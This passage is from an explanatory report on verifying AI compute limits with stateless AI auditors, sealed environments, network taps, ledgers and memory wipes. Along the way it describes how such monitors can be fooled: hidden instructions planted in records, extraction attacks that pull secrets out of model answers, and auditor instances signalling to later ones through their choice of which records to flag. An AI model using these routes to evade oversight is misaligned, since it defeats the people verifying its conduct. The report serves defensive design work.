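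All ten models revealed less after a failed check. A passed check raised disclosure in seven models and lowered it in the other three, including GPT-4o, which revealed about 71% less. The experiment used no real TEE, so it measured only how the models responded to reports about security. Still, an unsupported claim in the prompt had a larger average effect than the passed check that followed it. It would be safer to have ordinary software check the hardware and give the agent the secret only if the check succeeds.

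### Repeated dealings

An inspection agreement may last for years, and a record of past conduct helps sustain it. Suppose cheating once would gain a laboratory 10 units, and the agreement is worth 2 units a month to it. The laboratory would lose more than it gained if the regulator responded by suspending the agreement for more than five months, but a regulator that forgot the violation could not make this threat.

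Schlegel and Sun mostly treat the loss of reputation as an advantage. In one of their games, a gang extorts a different business each day and kills any owner who offers too little, so that later owners will pay more. If all the owners take the pill together while the gang watches, the gang gains nothing from its reputation and accepts low offers. An owner who forgets alone doesn't benefit, because the gang still has to intimidate the others. But collective forgetting would also erase a record of broken promises.

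There is little evidence on how AI agents behave in this situation. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports simulations in which GPT-5.1 agents traded expert services, where the expert knows more than the customer about what the customer needs. In one-off dealings, the agents largely failed to cooperate unless a rule made the experts liable or the experts preferred outcomes that were efficient overall. Liability rules could therefore help agents cooperate when nobody remembers past conduct.

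Bottazzi and Park also compared ordinary play of the board game Diplomacy with a version in which failed negotiations stayed secret. They expected secrecy to produce more alliances, but the AI players formed fewer and weaker ones. Bottazzi and Park suspect, but have not shown, that the players did not realise secrecy protected them. Stephenson and colleagues leave repeated dealings and reputation to future work.

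A regulator can deter cheating by keeping a list of monthly verdicts and punishing a laboratory for any "did not comply", even if every auditor forgets the records behind the verdicts. But the list would not reveal a training run split between March and April, so someone has to keep at least the March figure for each model and make it available to the April auditor.

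## Trusted Capable Model Environments: statelessness as a design requirement

The agents in the Information Bazaar forgot the information they didn't buy because the researchers ran the whole market and wrote the code that erased it. A laboratory and a regulator have no such neutral party between them. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed that a language model could be that party if the environment it ran in met certain conditions. They call this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME).

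Cryptographers use the term "trusted third party" for someone who receives secrets from both sides and announces only the agreed result. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025), sees two advantages in giving this job to an AI system: people can audit how it processed the data, and they can delete the system afterwards. But he calls the idea "still mostly science fiction today".

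### Two millionaires and a model

The standard example is a puzzle from 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much money they have. In a TCME, they would agree on four things:

- a model, such as Google's open model Gemma
- a prompt, which tells the model to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise
- a limit on inputs, so that A and B must each be a 32-bit whole number
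- a limit on outputs, so that only "first" and "second" can leave the environment.

A 32-bit number is too small to hold an instruction such as "always say first", and a choice between two words can reveal at most one bit, whatever happens inside the model.

If A agrees to run the comparison repeatedly, B could enter a made-up figure each time, halve the possible range with every answer, and work out A's exact fortune in 32 runs. A stateless model could not detect this because it keeps no record of earlier runs, so something outside the model has to count them.

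Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting the model. The model must be stateless, the flow of information must be fixed in advance and checkable by users, and the model must be trustworthy and capable of the task. They consider all three only partly achievable at present.

Their ideal version resembles a warhead inspection instrument. The parties would build an open model into a chip and compare X-rays of the chip with its blueprints. They would place it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and give it memory they can reliably erase. The device could answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and they could reset it by turning it off and on.

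### A formal definition

Shumailov and colleagues define a stateless model as one that cannot memorise, learn or retain anything from the data it handles. They want models to be stateless so that private data cannot leak from the model after the job, and so that the model cannot treat a user differently because of earlier dealings. A system can have either of these properties without the other.

Let *x*ₜ be the input to task *t*, and let *y*ₜ be everything an outsider can observe about that task, including the answer and how long it took. Earlier tasks have no influence on this one if

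P(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) = P(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ).

In words, once we know the current input, knowing the earlier inputs doesn't help us predict what the system will do.

Let *S*ₜ be the complete state of the system after task *t*, including its disks and logs. The task leaves no trace if *S*ₜ = *S*₀, meaning that the system is back in exactly the state it was in before the first task. If no task leaves a trace, no task can influence a later one. The reverse isn't true, because a log that no later instance can read can't affect the April audit but is still a trace.

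The no-influence property stops an auditor from pursuing plans across tasks, and the no-trace property stops secrets from accumulating. A counter that limits the number of runs violates both properties if it is part of the system, so the parties have to keep it outside the system and agree on what it may record.

Also, neither property restricts what can be in the current input, so a system would count as stateless even if the operator gave the April auditor a March report containing a hidden message.

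### The monthly audit as a TCME

Shumailov and colleagues describe a similar audit, in which a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data safely. Both sides approve a model and a prompt. The model then reads the code and the database, and it can output only "YES" or "NO". If it outputs "YES", meaning it found a problem, both sides are told.

For the compute audit, the laboratory and the regulator would agree on an open model and a prompt that states the limit of 100 units. The permitted outputs could be the same four codes as before.

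Restricting the inputs is harder. Compute records contain project names and job descriptions in ordinary language, which the parties want a language model to interpret. The parties could limit each description to 200 characters, but one short sentence may be enough to mislead the model. If they allowed only numbers, they would hardly need a model. A reader of Schneier's blog made this objection to a similar puzzle about incomes, which a trivial program could solve.

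Dividing the work between the language model and an ordinary program would make sense. Suppose the records list 90 units of training and 15 units of "evaluation" on the same model. The language model would decide whether the evaluation was really training. If it was, the program would add 15 to 90, compare 105 with the limit and send the code for "did not comply".

### What cryptography does better

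Multi-party computation, one of two older techniques for computing with secrets, lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. With five groups, one company might write its list as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the other as 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. One company builds an encrypted circuit that counts the positions where both lists have a 1. The other runs the circuit without seeing the first company's list, and the companies learn only that they share one group.

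For small problems like this, the encrypted circuit probably needs less computation than a language model. It needs more as the companies add detail, and nobody knows how to write a precise circuit for a question such as "was this evaluation really training?"

The parties could run the language model itself under encryption, but this is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a multi-party system that takes about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. At that rate, a 200-token explanation would take almost 17 hours.

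Graph colouring is a classic use of zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the preloaded tubes in warhead inspection. Someone claims to have coloured a network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match, and wants to prove it without showing the colours. In a TCME, the model would check the colouring and report only whether it was valid.

Shumailov and colleagues tested whether a model could do this reliably. They generated 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check a colouring of each. Its overall accuracy was 35%. Its "YES" answers were correct 83% of the time, but it gave that answer for only 14% of the valid colourings.

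The 83% is less impressive than it sounds. If the researchers calculated these figures in the usual way, about 73% of the colourings must have been valid, so a program that always answered "YES" would have been right 73% of the time. The model accepted 14% of the valid colourings and roughly 8% of the invalid ones, so its answers were little help in telling the two apart.

Newer models would presumably do much better, but there is little reason to use one for this. The researchers noticed that Gemini wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly itself, which also supports giving the audit's arithmetic to an ordinary program.

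| Method | What it could do in the monthly audit | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | Add figures that different parties hold and compare the total with 100 | Mathematical assumptions and, in some versions, that the parties do not collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Show that the figures in a committed record add up to no more than 100 | The mathematics of the proof system |
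| TCME | Judge whether a job labelled "evaluation" was really training | The model's judgement and the environment around it |

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that a TCME offers weaker guarantees than cryptography. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure if certain mathematical problems are hard, but nobody can write a similar proof for a question in ordinary English, because the question is imprecise.

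### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Companies have started to build large services around statelessness. The main example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to use a person's data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even in logs or for debugging. Apple's staff are not supposed to be able to see the data either.

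Apple wanted technical enforcement because outsiders have no good way to check an ordinary promise. An engineer repairing a server could copy live data by mistake, or a software update could add a log that nobody outside the company knows about. Private Cloud Compute therefore has no remote login for engineers and no general-purpose logging. Only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand can leave a server.

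When a request ends, the program that ran the model deletes the user's data. The system also periodically replaces the areas of memory that handled user data, in case any remains. When the server's security chip restarts, it creates a new random key for the encrypted storage and keeps no copy of the old one, so nobody can decrypt any old data still on the disk.

The strongest guarantee therefore applies at a restart. Between restarts, users depend on Apple's software to delete each request properly. Restarting after every request would be impractical for a service used by millions of people, but an AI auditor that runs once a month could restart after every run.

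Outsiders can check a good deal of this. Before a device sends anything, it uses remote attestation to confirm that the server's software matches an entry in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove them without detection. Researchers can download the software, run it in a simulated server on a Mac and claim a reward for finding serious flaws. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it, so a device may trust software that no outsider has examined yet. A laboratory and a regulator should insist on examining the software before trusting it.

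Apple also commissions independent audits, the latest of which covers the year to 30 April 2026. The auditors examine how Apple sets up and monitors the servers and protects the information in them, but they give no opinion on the AI services. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, states that the promise of statelessness can hold only if Apple uses the system to run models, not to train them.

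One of Apple's defences would not help an AI auditor much. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might get physical access to a server and read data during processing, so it makes individual users hard to find. An outside company hides each device's internet address, and each device encrypts its request for only a few of the servers. Someone who broke into one server would get a small, random share of requests. A monthly audit would not be mixed in with many other users' requests, so a spy who knew the schedule would know exactly which machine to attack and when.

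### A flaw that attestation did not reveal

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026), from the security company Sentry, described a serious flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Sentry researcher Drinor Selmanaj found that an attacker could add files to a server while it was starting up. The files remained when the server began normal work, and Selmanaj used one to redirect some of the server's activity records to his own machine.

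The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) reports that these records included the length and timing of requests, but the researcher's published work did not show any theft of the text. He worked in Apple's research environment, and no attack on the live service was reported. Apple fixed the flaw and paid him $150,000.

The altered server and a clean one looked the same in every attestation field that Selmanaj could inspect. The attestation apparently covered the published software but not all the settings that affected its behavior. An attestation for the monthly audit would need to cover settings as well as the program and the model's weights.

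Apple's openness helped, since Selmanaj found the flaw with tools that Apple gives to researchers. But he found it about two years after Apple announced the system. A laboratory that relied on the same design could not have known about the weakness until then.

### Leftover data and leaks during the task

Graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, keep working data in several kinds of memory. If nobody clears that memory between programs, the next program may be able to read the previous one's data. Apple reduces this risk by replacing used memory, but the data may remain until the next replacement.

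A shared prompt cache breaks the no-influence property even if no one ever sees the stored text, because it can reveal that someone has already used a particular prompt opening. Turning the cache off would slow a monthly audit very little.

Other leaks happen while the model is working, so deleting the data afterwards doesn't prevent them. Shumailov and colleagues warn of timing attacks on TEEs and of attacks that measure power use or electromagnetic signals, and they expect TCMEs to have the same problem.

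Duddu and He dealt with two leaks of this kind. A language model writes one token at a time, so a longer answer takes longer. If the model is listing what two secret files have in common, the delay reveals roughly how much they share. To prevent this, they made the model produce the same number of tokens every time and discarded the padding.

An observer may also learn something by seeing which records a system opens. In the audit, a laboratory that saw the auditor return to one file would know which job looked suspicious. When the system fetched only the records most similar to a question, an observer who saw which ones it opened could pick out a relevant record 63% of the time. Duddu and He reduced this to 5% by having the model read every record in a fixed order, but this method becomes impractical above about 100,000 records. They did not study attacks on the TEE hardware itself.

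### What graphics processors offer in 2026

Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no way to ensure statelessness or the confidentiality of data in memory. Yet Duddu and He ran their system on an H100 in its confidential mode.

The disagreement is probably about what counts as confidentiality in memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that confidential computing on ordinary processors encrypts the data in the computer's main memory. The H100 instead sets aside a protected region of its own memory and uses firewalls to stop the main processor and other graphics chips from reading it, according to an article in ACM Queue. Inside the region, the chip handles data at full speed. NVIDIA encrypts the data and commands that travel between the main processor and the graphics chip. This design should stop an operator who tries to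 read the memory with software, but it offers less assurance against someone with the equipment to probe the chip.

NVIDIA's newer chips offer more protection. One Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, also encrypts traffic between the processor and its separate memory chips. The larger B200 and B300 systems offer encrypted links between up to eight graphics processors, and NVIDIA claims they run at up to 98% of normal speed. *Confidential AI Solutions* says the next generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. These are the manufacturer's own claims, but confidential processing with large models now looks practical.

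A TEE protects whatever program is running inside it, including one that secretly saves the March records for April, so it doesn't guarantee statelessness. The parties still have to either check that the program clears its data or reset the machine between jobs.

Apple's recent work suggests that it sees the problem similarly. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a version that runs on Google's servers with Nvidia chips. In addition to using confidential computing, Apple runs the model on shared software that it replaces after a short time, and it keeps the encryption keys on a separate virtual machine. For parts that could leak user data, it bases attestation on hardware from at least two independent companies, so one dishonest manufacturer should not be able to fake the result.

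Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview in summer 2026. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported in July that an updated security guide would follow later that year and that Apple would also keep running its own servers.

Turning the machine off and on between jobs is expensive for a busy commercial service but would cost little for a monthly audit. The laboratory would want to watch the operator do it, or use one of the proposed methods for proving erasure without trusting the chip. It would also have to handle the disks separately, because they keep their data without power.

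### Mistakes, manipulation and permitted answers

A perfectly stateless auditor can still reach the wrong verdict, and once the operator deletes its reasoning, nobody can review it. South (2025) notes in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* that privacy can conflict with auditability, which includes being able to trace what happened when something goes wrong.

Duddu and He have the TEE sign a hash of the model, the prompt, the input and the answer. If the laboratory keeps its March records, a new instance could repeat the audit months later, and both sides could confirm from this signed receipt that the model and data were the same. Like any attestation, the receipt would not show that the answer was right.

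A laboratory might also exploit the auditor's lack of memory by submitting records more than once. Suppose a misleading set of records has an 8% chance of passing, about the rate at which Gemini accepted invalid colourings. If the laboratory submitted twelve slightly different versions and the results were independent, it would have a 63% chance of getting at least one "complied" verdict. The operator can prevent this by allowing only one submission a month and enforcing that limit outside the model.

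That rule does not stop the laboratory from practising beforehand. Full attestation in effect requires an open model, and Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can develop misleading inputs on their own copy. Schneier likes that both sides could test the model themselves as often as they wanted before trusting it, but a dishonest laboratory could use those tests to try thousands of job descriptions and submit the one that worked. The regulator could choose at random from several approved models on the day of the audit, but a description that fools one model may well fool the others.

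The auditor may also put a secret into an answer that it is allowed to give. Duddu and He tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters running inside a TEE, which protected the computation but did not keep secrets out of the answers. In one task, the models answered questions about documents in which certain names, places and dates were secret. Ordinary questions revealed a secret at most 2% of the time. Questions designed to extract secrets worked every time on two of the models and 57% of the time on the third.

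Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. With both measures, exact copies of secrets appeared in about 1% of answers to the hostile questions. Training alone was less reliable. In a database task, it raised one model's leak rate from 61% to 89% when the questions asked for secrets indirectly, and the checking model brought the rate down to 5%.

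The true rates may be higher because the researchers counted only secrets that software had identified beforehand. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to judge whether paraphrased secrets had got through, so it could have missed the same leaks both times.

The four permitted codes would block most of these leaks, although even a one-bit answer can do harm. A regulator that receives "did not comply" will probably ask why, and if the auditor replies in ordinary sentences, the laboratory again has to rely on a model to recognise its secrets and leave them out.

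## Auditing AI data centres between rival states: records kept outside the model

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, neither could fine the other or take it to court, as a regulator can with a laboratory, and each would expect the other's government to help its companies cheat. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes an audit for this situation. The design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper is a working draft, released so that specialists could point out mistakes, and the design has not reached the prototype stage.

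As a worst case, the draft assumes that the prover is a government working with all of its companies to hide a violation, and that the verifier is another government that wants to steal the prover's models and code. Neither trusts chips made by the other. Arms-control engineers spent decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, with little success, so Cankaya looks for a system that doesn't need such electronics.

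Cankaya expects that checking totals, such as the monthly audit's limit of 100 units per model, would not be enough to catch hidden AI work. A treaty might also restrict companies to deploying approved models, or forbid uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. To check compliance with those rules, the verifier needs evidence about individual jobs.

### From the wire to the archive

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp the traffic on its network. In Cankaya's design, the verifier places taps on the cables that connect groups of AI servers to the outside world. For servers that answer customers, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips.

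Suppose a customer asks a chatbot in the data centre to summarise a contract. The request and the answer pass the tap, mixed with file transfers, maintenance commands and other customers' traffic. The tap cannot identify which bytes belong to the request. It divides the stream into blocks and hashes each one.

The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest listing what each run of hashes covers, for example "one request and its answer". Like the March hash in the monthly audit, these hashes commit the prover to the traffic without revealing the contract.

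The prover has good reason to distrust the tap, which reads everything and belongs to a rival. The tap's output therefore travels along an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the prover sees exactly what the verifier sees. The prover recalculates each hash from its own copy of the traffic and would notice anything extra. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. The prover's equipment also converts the signal from light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light. It can also send the hashes in batches to disguise their timing. The verifier gets a copy of the converted signal to confirm that the prover changed nothing.

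Both sides have to trust the splitter, but it is only strands of glass fused together, and they can examine it under a microscope.

### Opening a sample

The verifier can later choose some hashes at random and demand a check of the traffic behind them. The prover feeds that traffic into a sealed auditing environment inside its own data centre, so confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The environment contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. It might fill only three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

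Each set of computers works through the same steps:

1. It hashes the traffic and compares the result with the hash from the tap.
2. It reassembles the customer's request and the chatbot's answer, and checks them against the manifest.
3. It runs the declared model on the same request to see whether the same answer comes out.
4. It checks whether the job was allowed.

The third step catches a prover who used the chips for something else and invented a harmless record. This step is difficult because chips round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Cankaya argues that an exact repeat is possible if the prover records the hardware, the software, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together.

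A computer simple enough for the verifier to trust would probably be too slow to run a large model. It can instead send the request to a fast, untrusted machine, withhold the answer that the prover claimed, and compare the two answers. The fast machine can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed answer.

Some rules in the fourth step are simple, such as requiring the model to be on the approved list. Others need judgement, and for these the environment could run inspector agents, which are language models that read the records and return a verdict. Cankaya mentions one that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's Claude. It used readings such as power draw and temperature to tell training from ordinary use.

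The three sets of computers then compare verdicts and release output only if the verdicts match. If the job was allowed, the output might be only a list of the hashes they checked. If it wasn't, the output could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. A computer could still be rigged to disagree, and each disagreement would give the verifier one bit of information. The parties must therefore agree on how many disagreements they will tolerate before they investigate.

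### What the inspecting model can forget

After the check, the operator can delete the inspector agent's copy of everything it read. The prover still has the records, and the verifier still has the hashes needed to detect any change to them.

Suppose an agent in 2026 accepts a job labelled "evaluation", and in 2028 researchers find a reliable sign that such jobs were really training. A new agent can open the 2026 record, confirm from its hash that nobody has changed it, and look for the sign. A prover who cheats now would have to guess what inspection software will be able to detect years later. An auditor's own notes, even if perfectly remembered, would be less useful than the record because they would leave out details that seemed unimportant in 2026.

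This arrangement also limits how many secrets accumulate. A thief who broke into the verifier's store would find only hashes. The prover's archive would be far more valuable, but it holds secrets the prover already had.

Keeping records outside the model does less to stop an agent from pursuing plans across tasks. An agent that chooses which of 300 records to flag can pass a message of up to 300 bits to any later instance that sees the list. Comparing results from three sets of computers protects against one dishonest machine, but if all three run the same model, they may flag the same records for the same bad reason. It would be safer to show later instances the records without the earlier flags.

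### How many checks are enough

Repeating every job would take about as much computing power as the original work, so the verifier has to rely on samples. If a fraction *p* of jobs break the rules, one random check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of jobs break the rules, 300 checks will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the rate is 0.1%, the same confidence takes 3,000 checks.

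| Number of checks | Chance of detection if 1% of jobs break the rules | Chance of detection if 0.1% do |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of jobs doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a large one. But a small fraction of its jobs can still be a large number. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of requests broke the rules, but that could still be up to 17 million requests a day.

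Repeated checks can catch rare violations. If the prover breaks the rules in 0.01% of requests, 3,000 checks a day have a 26% chance of catching a violation on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days.

Even a 26% chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid detection every time. A state loses by cheating, on average, if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. At 26%, the penalty has to be about four times the gain.

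Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed environment for some of these checks. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya calculates that at that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could rule out a violation rate above 0.028%. Leading models are much larger, so their proofs would take more computation. A proof that a certain model wrote an answer also does not show whether someone used the answer for fraud.

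### Fifty permitted jobs

The sampling formula does not help detect a training run split into permitted parts, like the one divided between March and April in the monthly audit. Suppose a treaty sets the same limit of 100 units, and a company splits a 200-unit run into 50 jobs of 4 units each. Each job loads the model that the previous job saved, trains it further and saves the result.

The company declares each job as a small experiment. Every record matches its hash, every repeat gives the right result, and no job comes near 100 units. The fraction of jobs that break the rules is zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection, however many checks the verifier makes.

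To catch the company, the auditor has to know which model each job started from. A short ledger would be enough, with letters standing for the hashes of the model files:

| Job | Starting model | Resulting model | Units used | Running total |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | None | A | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | A | B | 4 | 8 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 25 | X | Y | 4 | 100 |
| 26 | Y | Z | 4 | 104 |

To check job 26, a new auditor instance needs only that job's record and the row for job 25. An ordinary program can write each row, the prover can store it and the verifier can keep its hash. The auditor confirms that the row for job 25 is unchanged, adds 4 to 100 and reports a violation. In the monthly audit, by contrast, the December auditor had to read up to twelve months of records. The rows' fixed format also gives an agent nowhere to write a note to its successor.

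The company might try to break the chain by changing one number in model Y, which would give the file a new hash. The ledger therefore needs a rule that every starting model must either match an earlier result or be completely new.

The company could then falsely declare that job 26 started from a new model. This would make one banned run look like two permitted runs of 100 units each. If the company ran 10,000 jobs that month and the auditor checked 3,000 of them at random, the sample would have only a 30% chance of including the false entry. The auditor should therefore check every job that claims to start from scratch. Repeating the first few steps of the job should reveal a false claim, because a new model makes far more errors than one that has already had 100 units of training.

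Merged models complicate the ledger. Suppose ten jobs each start from a copy of the same model, which took 60 units to train, and train it for 4 more units. The company then combines the results. Adding the ten running totals gives 640, but the work took 60 + 40 = 100 units. To avoid counting the first 60 units ten times, the ledger has to list the earlier jobs behind each model, which reveals more about the company's research to any instance that reads it.

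The jobs may also take place in different buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out one large training run. It describes compute accounting, in which a data centre registers what its chips did, the verifier checks part of the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. This would expose undeclared use of the chips. But the company declared all the hours for the 50 jobs, so the method would catch them only if someone also connected the jobs to one another, and for that the ledger would have to cover every site.

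In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a small violation on declared work and another on hidden work could add up to a large one. They suggest a safety margin, such as halving the limit for each. With 50 jobs, the limit would have to fall to 2 units per job, which would ban much harmless research.

Forbidden uses are harder to connect than training jobs. A customer could ask an approved model 200 questions that each seem innocent but together amount to a plan for an attack, and an inspector would have no running total to carry forward. The inspector would have to read all of that customer's requests together, as the December auditor had to read a year of records.

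### Proving that a machine has forgotten

Taps record only what crosses a cable, so a prover could leave data in a server's memory for a later, undeclared job. Cankaya therefore suggests memory wipes that the verifier can check without trusting the machine.

The machine fills its whole memory with random-looking numbers that the verifier can predict. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a very short deadline. The numbers can't be compressed, so a machine that has kept other data won't have room for all of them, and it will eventually fail to answer.

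Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports early tests of this method. Sending enough random numbers to fill a rack of servers, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours on a standard link. The engineers instead sent a short starting value from which the machine calculated the rest. Each number depends on earlier ones, so a cheat who discarded a number would have to rebuild it from others. In one calculation, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes within a one-millisecond deadline, but rebuilding a missing number would take at least 65,536.

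The team first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, along with an attached disk. Based on tests with Nvidia's H200 chips, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of the larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. Disks slow down during long writes, and one advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160. The team corrected its first published results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

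*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses the speed of a hashing task to tell whether data sits in a graphics chip's own memory or elsewhere, without relying on the chip's built-in software.

A laboratory could use the same kind of wipe to check that an AI auditor has forgotten its records. If the auditor's machine had no disks, the wipe would take less than an hour a month. But some software has to keep running to carry out the wipe, and Amodo Design hopes to reduce the memory it occupies to less than one gibibyte, or about a billion bytes.

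One gibibyte is too small to hold a large model, which takes up hundreds of times as much space, but it could hold the text of more than a thousand novels, and probably all of the March compute records. Proof of erasure is therefore stronger evidence against a hidden training run than against a hidden copy of a secret. This gives the laboratory another reason to keep the auditor's machine, as Cankaya's design in effect allows by putting the auditing environment in the prover's building.

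### False alarms

Even an inspector agent that wrongly flags only one honest job in a thousand would raise three false alarms on average in 3,000 checks of a completely honest prover, with a 95% chance of at least one. The same number of checks would also have a 95% chance of catching a prover who breaks the rules 0.1% of the time.

Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating. But if the prover could blame every violation on a fault, the checks would deter nobody. The draft calls for tests beforehand to identify common faults, and for an agreed series of investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and a temporary shutdown of the data centre or a partial penalty.

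The archive makes it easy to get a second opinion, because a different model can read the same record. If the two models made mistakes independently, both would wrongly flag the same job only once in a million. Models often share training data and methods, so their mistakes probably overlap, and a person may still have to look at the record. The verifier should also record the hashes of jobs it has cleared, so nobody investigates them twice.

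An inspector agent may also miss violations. The prover writes many of the records that the agent reads, and could hide instructions to the agent in them. If such instructions or ordinary error made the agent miss half of all violations, the verifier would need roughly twice as many checks for the same confidence.

### Missing records and hidden sites

The prover holds the only readable copy of the evidence and might destroy it. In Cankaya's design, a missing record counts as a failed check. But if the penalty for a violation were severe and the penalty for a missing record mild, a prover who had committed a violation would choose to destroy the record. The penalty for missing records therefore has to be about as large as the penalty for the violation they might have revealed, so an honest prover needs good backups. Baker and colleagues mention a similar practice in nuclear inspections, where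 a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a serious violation.

Keeping records for years also has a downside for people outside the agreement, because the archive contains customers' requests, which some companies promise not to keep. Sealed logs are meant to resolve this conflict.

Information could also leave the servers without passing a tap, for example as radio signals or small changes in power use. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, copying out a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years, so this limit works well against the theft of a secretly trained model. But the same channel could carry about ten million characters of text a day, which makes the limit less effective against secret use.

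A data centre that the prover never declared would have no taps. Baker and colleagues note that a prover will choose the way of cheating that is least likely to be detected, so perfect audits of known sites achieve little if it is easy to build a secret one. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, because few companies make them and a secret building may be hard to find. Auditors cannot use records of activity at the declared sites to learn what a missing chip is doing.

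### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend that states not depend on any one method. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement on large-scale AI. They define large-scale as using thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | The verifier may not trust the manufacturer, and some chips may need replacing |
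| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether the declared jobs account for all the activity | The analysis still has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
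| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Cankaya's system belongs mainly to the second layer and deliberately avoids relying on the first. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers are available much sooner, and all depend on human memory. An engineer who worked on 20 of the 50 small jobs might realise that they formed one project, even if every AI auditor missed it.

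### Human inspectors inside the laboratory

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine equipment and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computing use, but not change anything. They might direct AI agents to search this material for possible violations.

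Such inspectors would have a good chance of catching the company with the 50 jobs. They could read the project plan, see that one team had submitted all the jobs and ask its manager why. They would remember the answer and notice if it changed a month later. Memory limits on the AI agents would protect few secrets, because the people directing the agents would remember the findings.

The proposal accepts that inspectors will learn trade secrets. Some of these secrets already spread when employees change jobs, publish research and share discoveries widely inside their companies, and AI Frontiers argues that a determined state could steal most of the rest. On this view, inspection reveals little that a rival couldn't get anyway.

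This argument is fairly convincing for general research ideas, which spread quickly, but weaker for security secrets. The inspectors would have about as much visibility as the company's head of security, so they would learn how it protects its models, which could help their government steal them later. They could also see how everything fits together, whereas a spy gets only scattered pieces of information. The argument also depends on poor security, so the better a company's defences become, the more it would lose by allowing inspection.

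The main advantage of human inspection is that it could begin soon. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of research, and that physical access could often take their place. According to AI Frontiers, inspections would buy time to develop better technology. States could therefore start with human inspectors and switch to sealed machines later.

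## Auditor-in-a-box: sealed logs as an alternative to zero data retention

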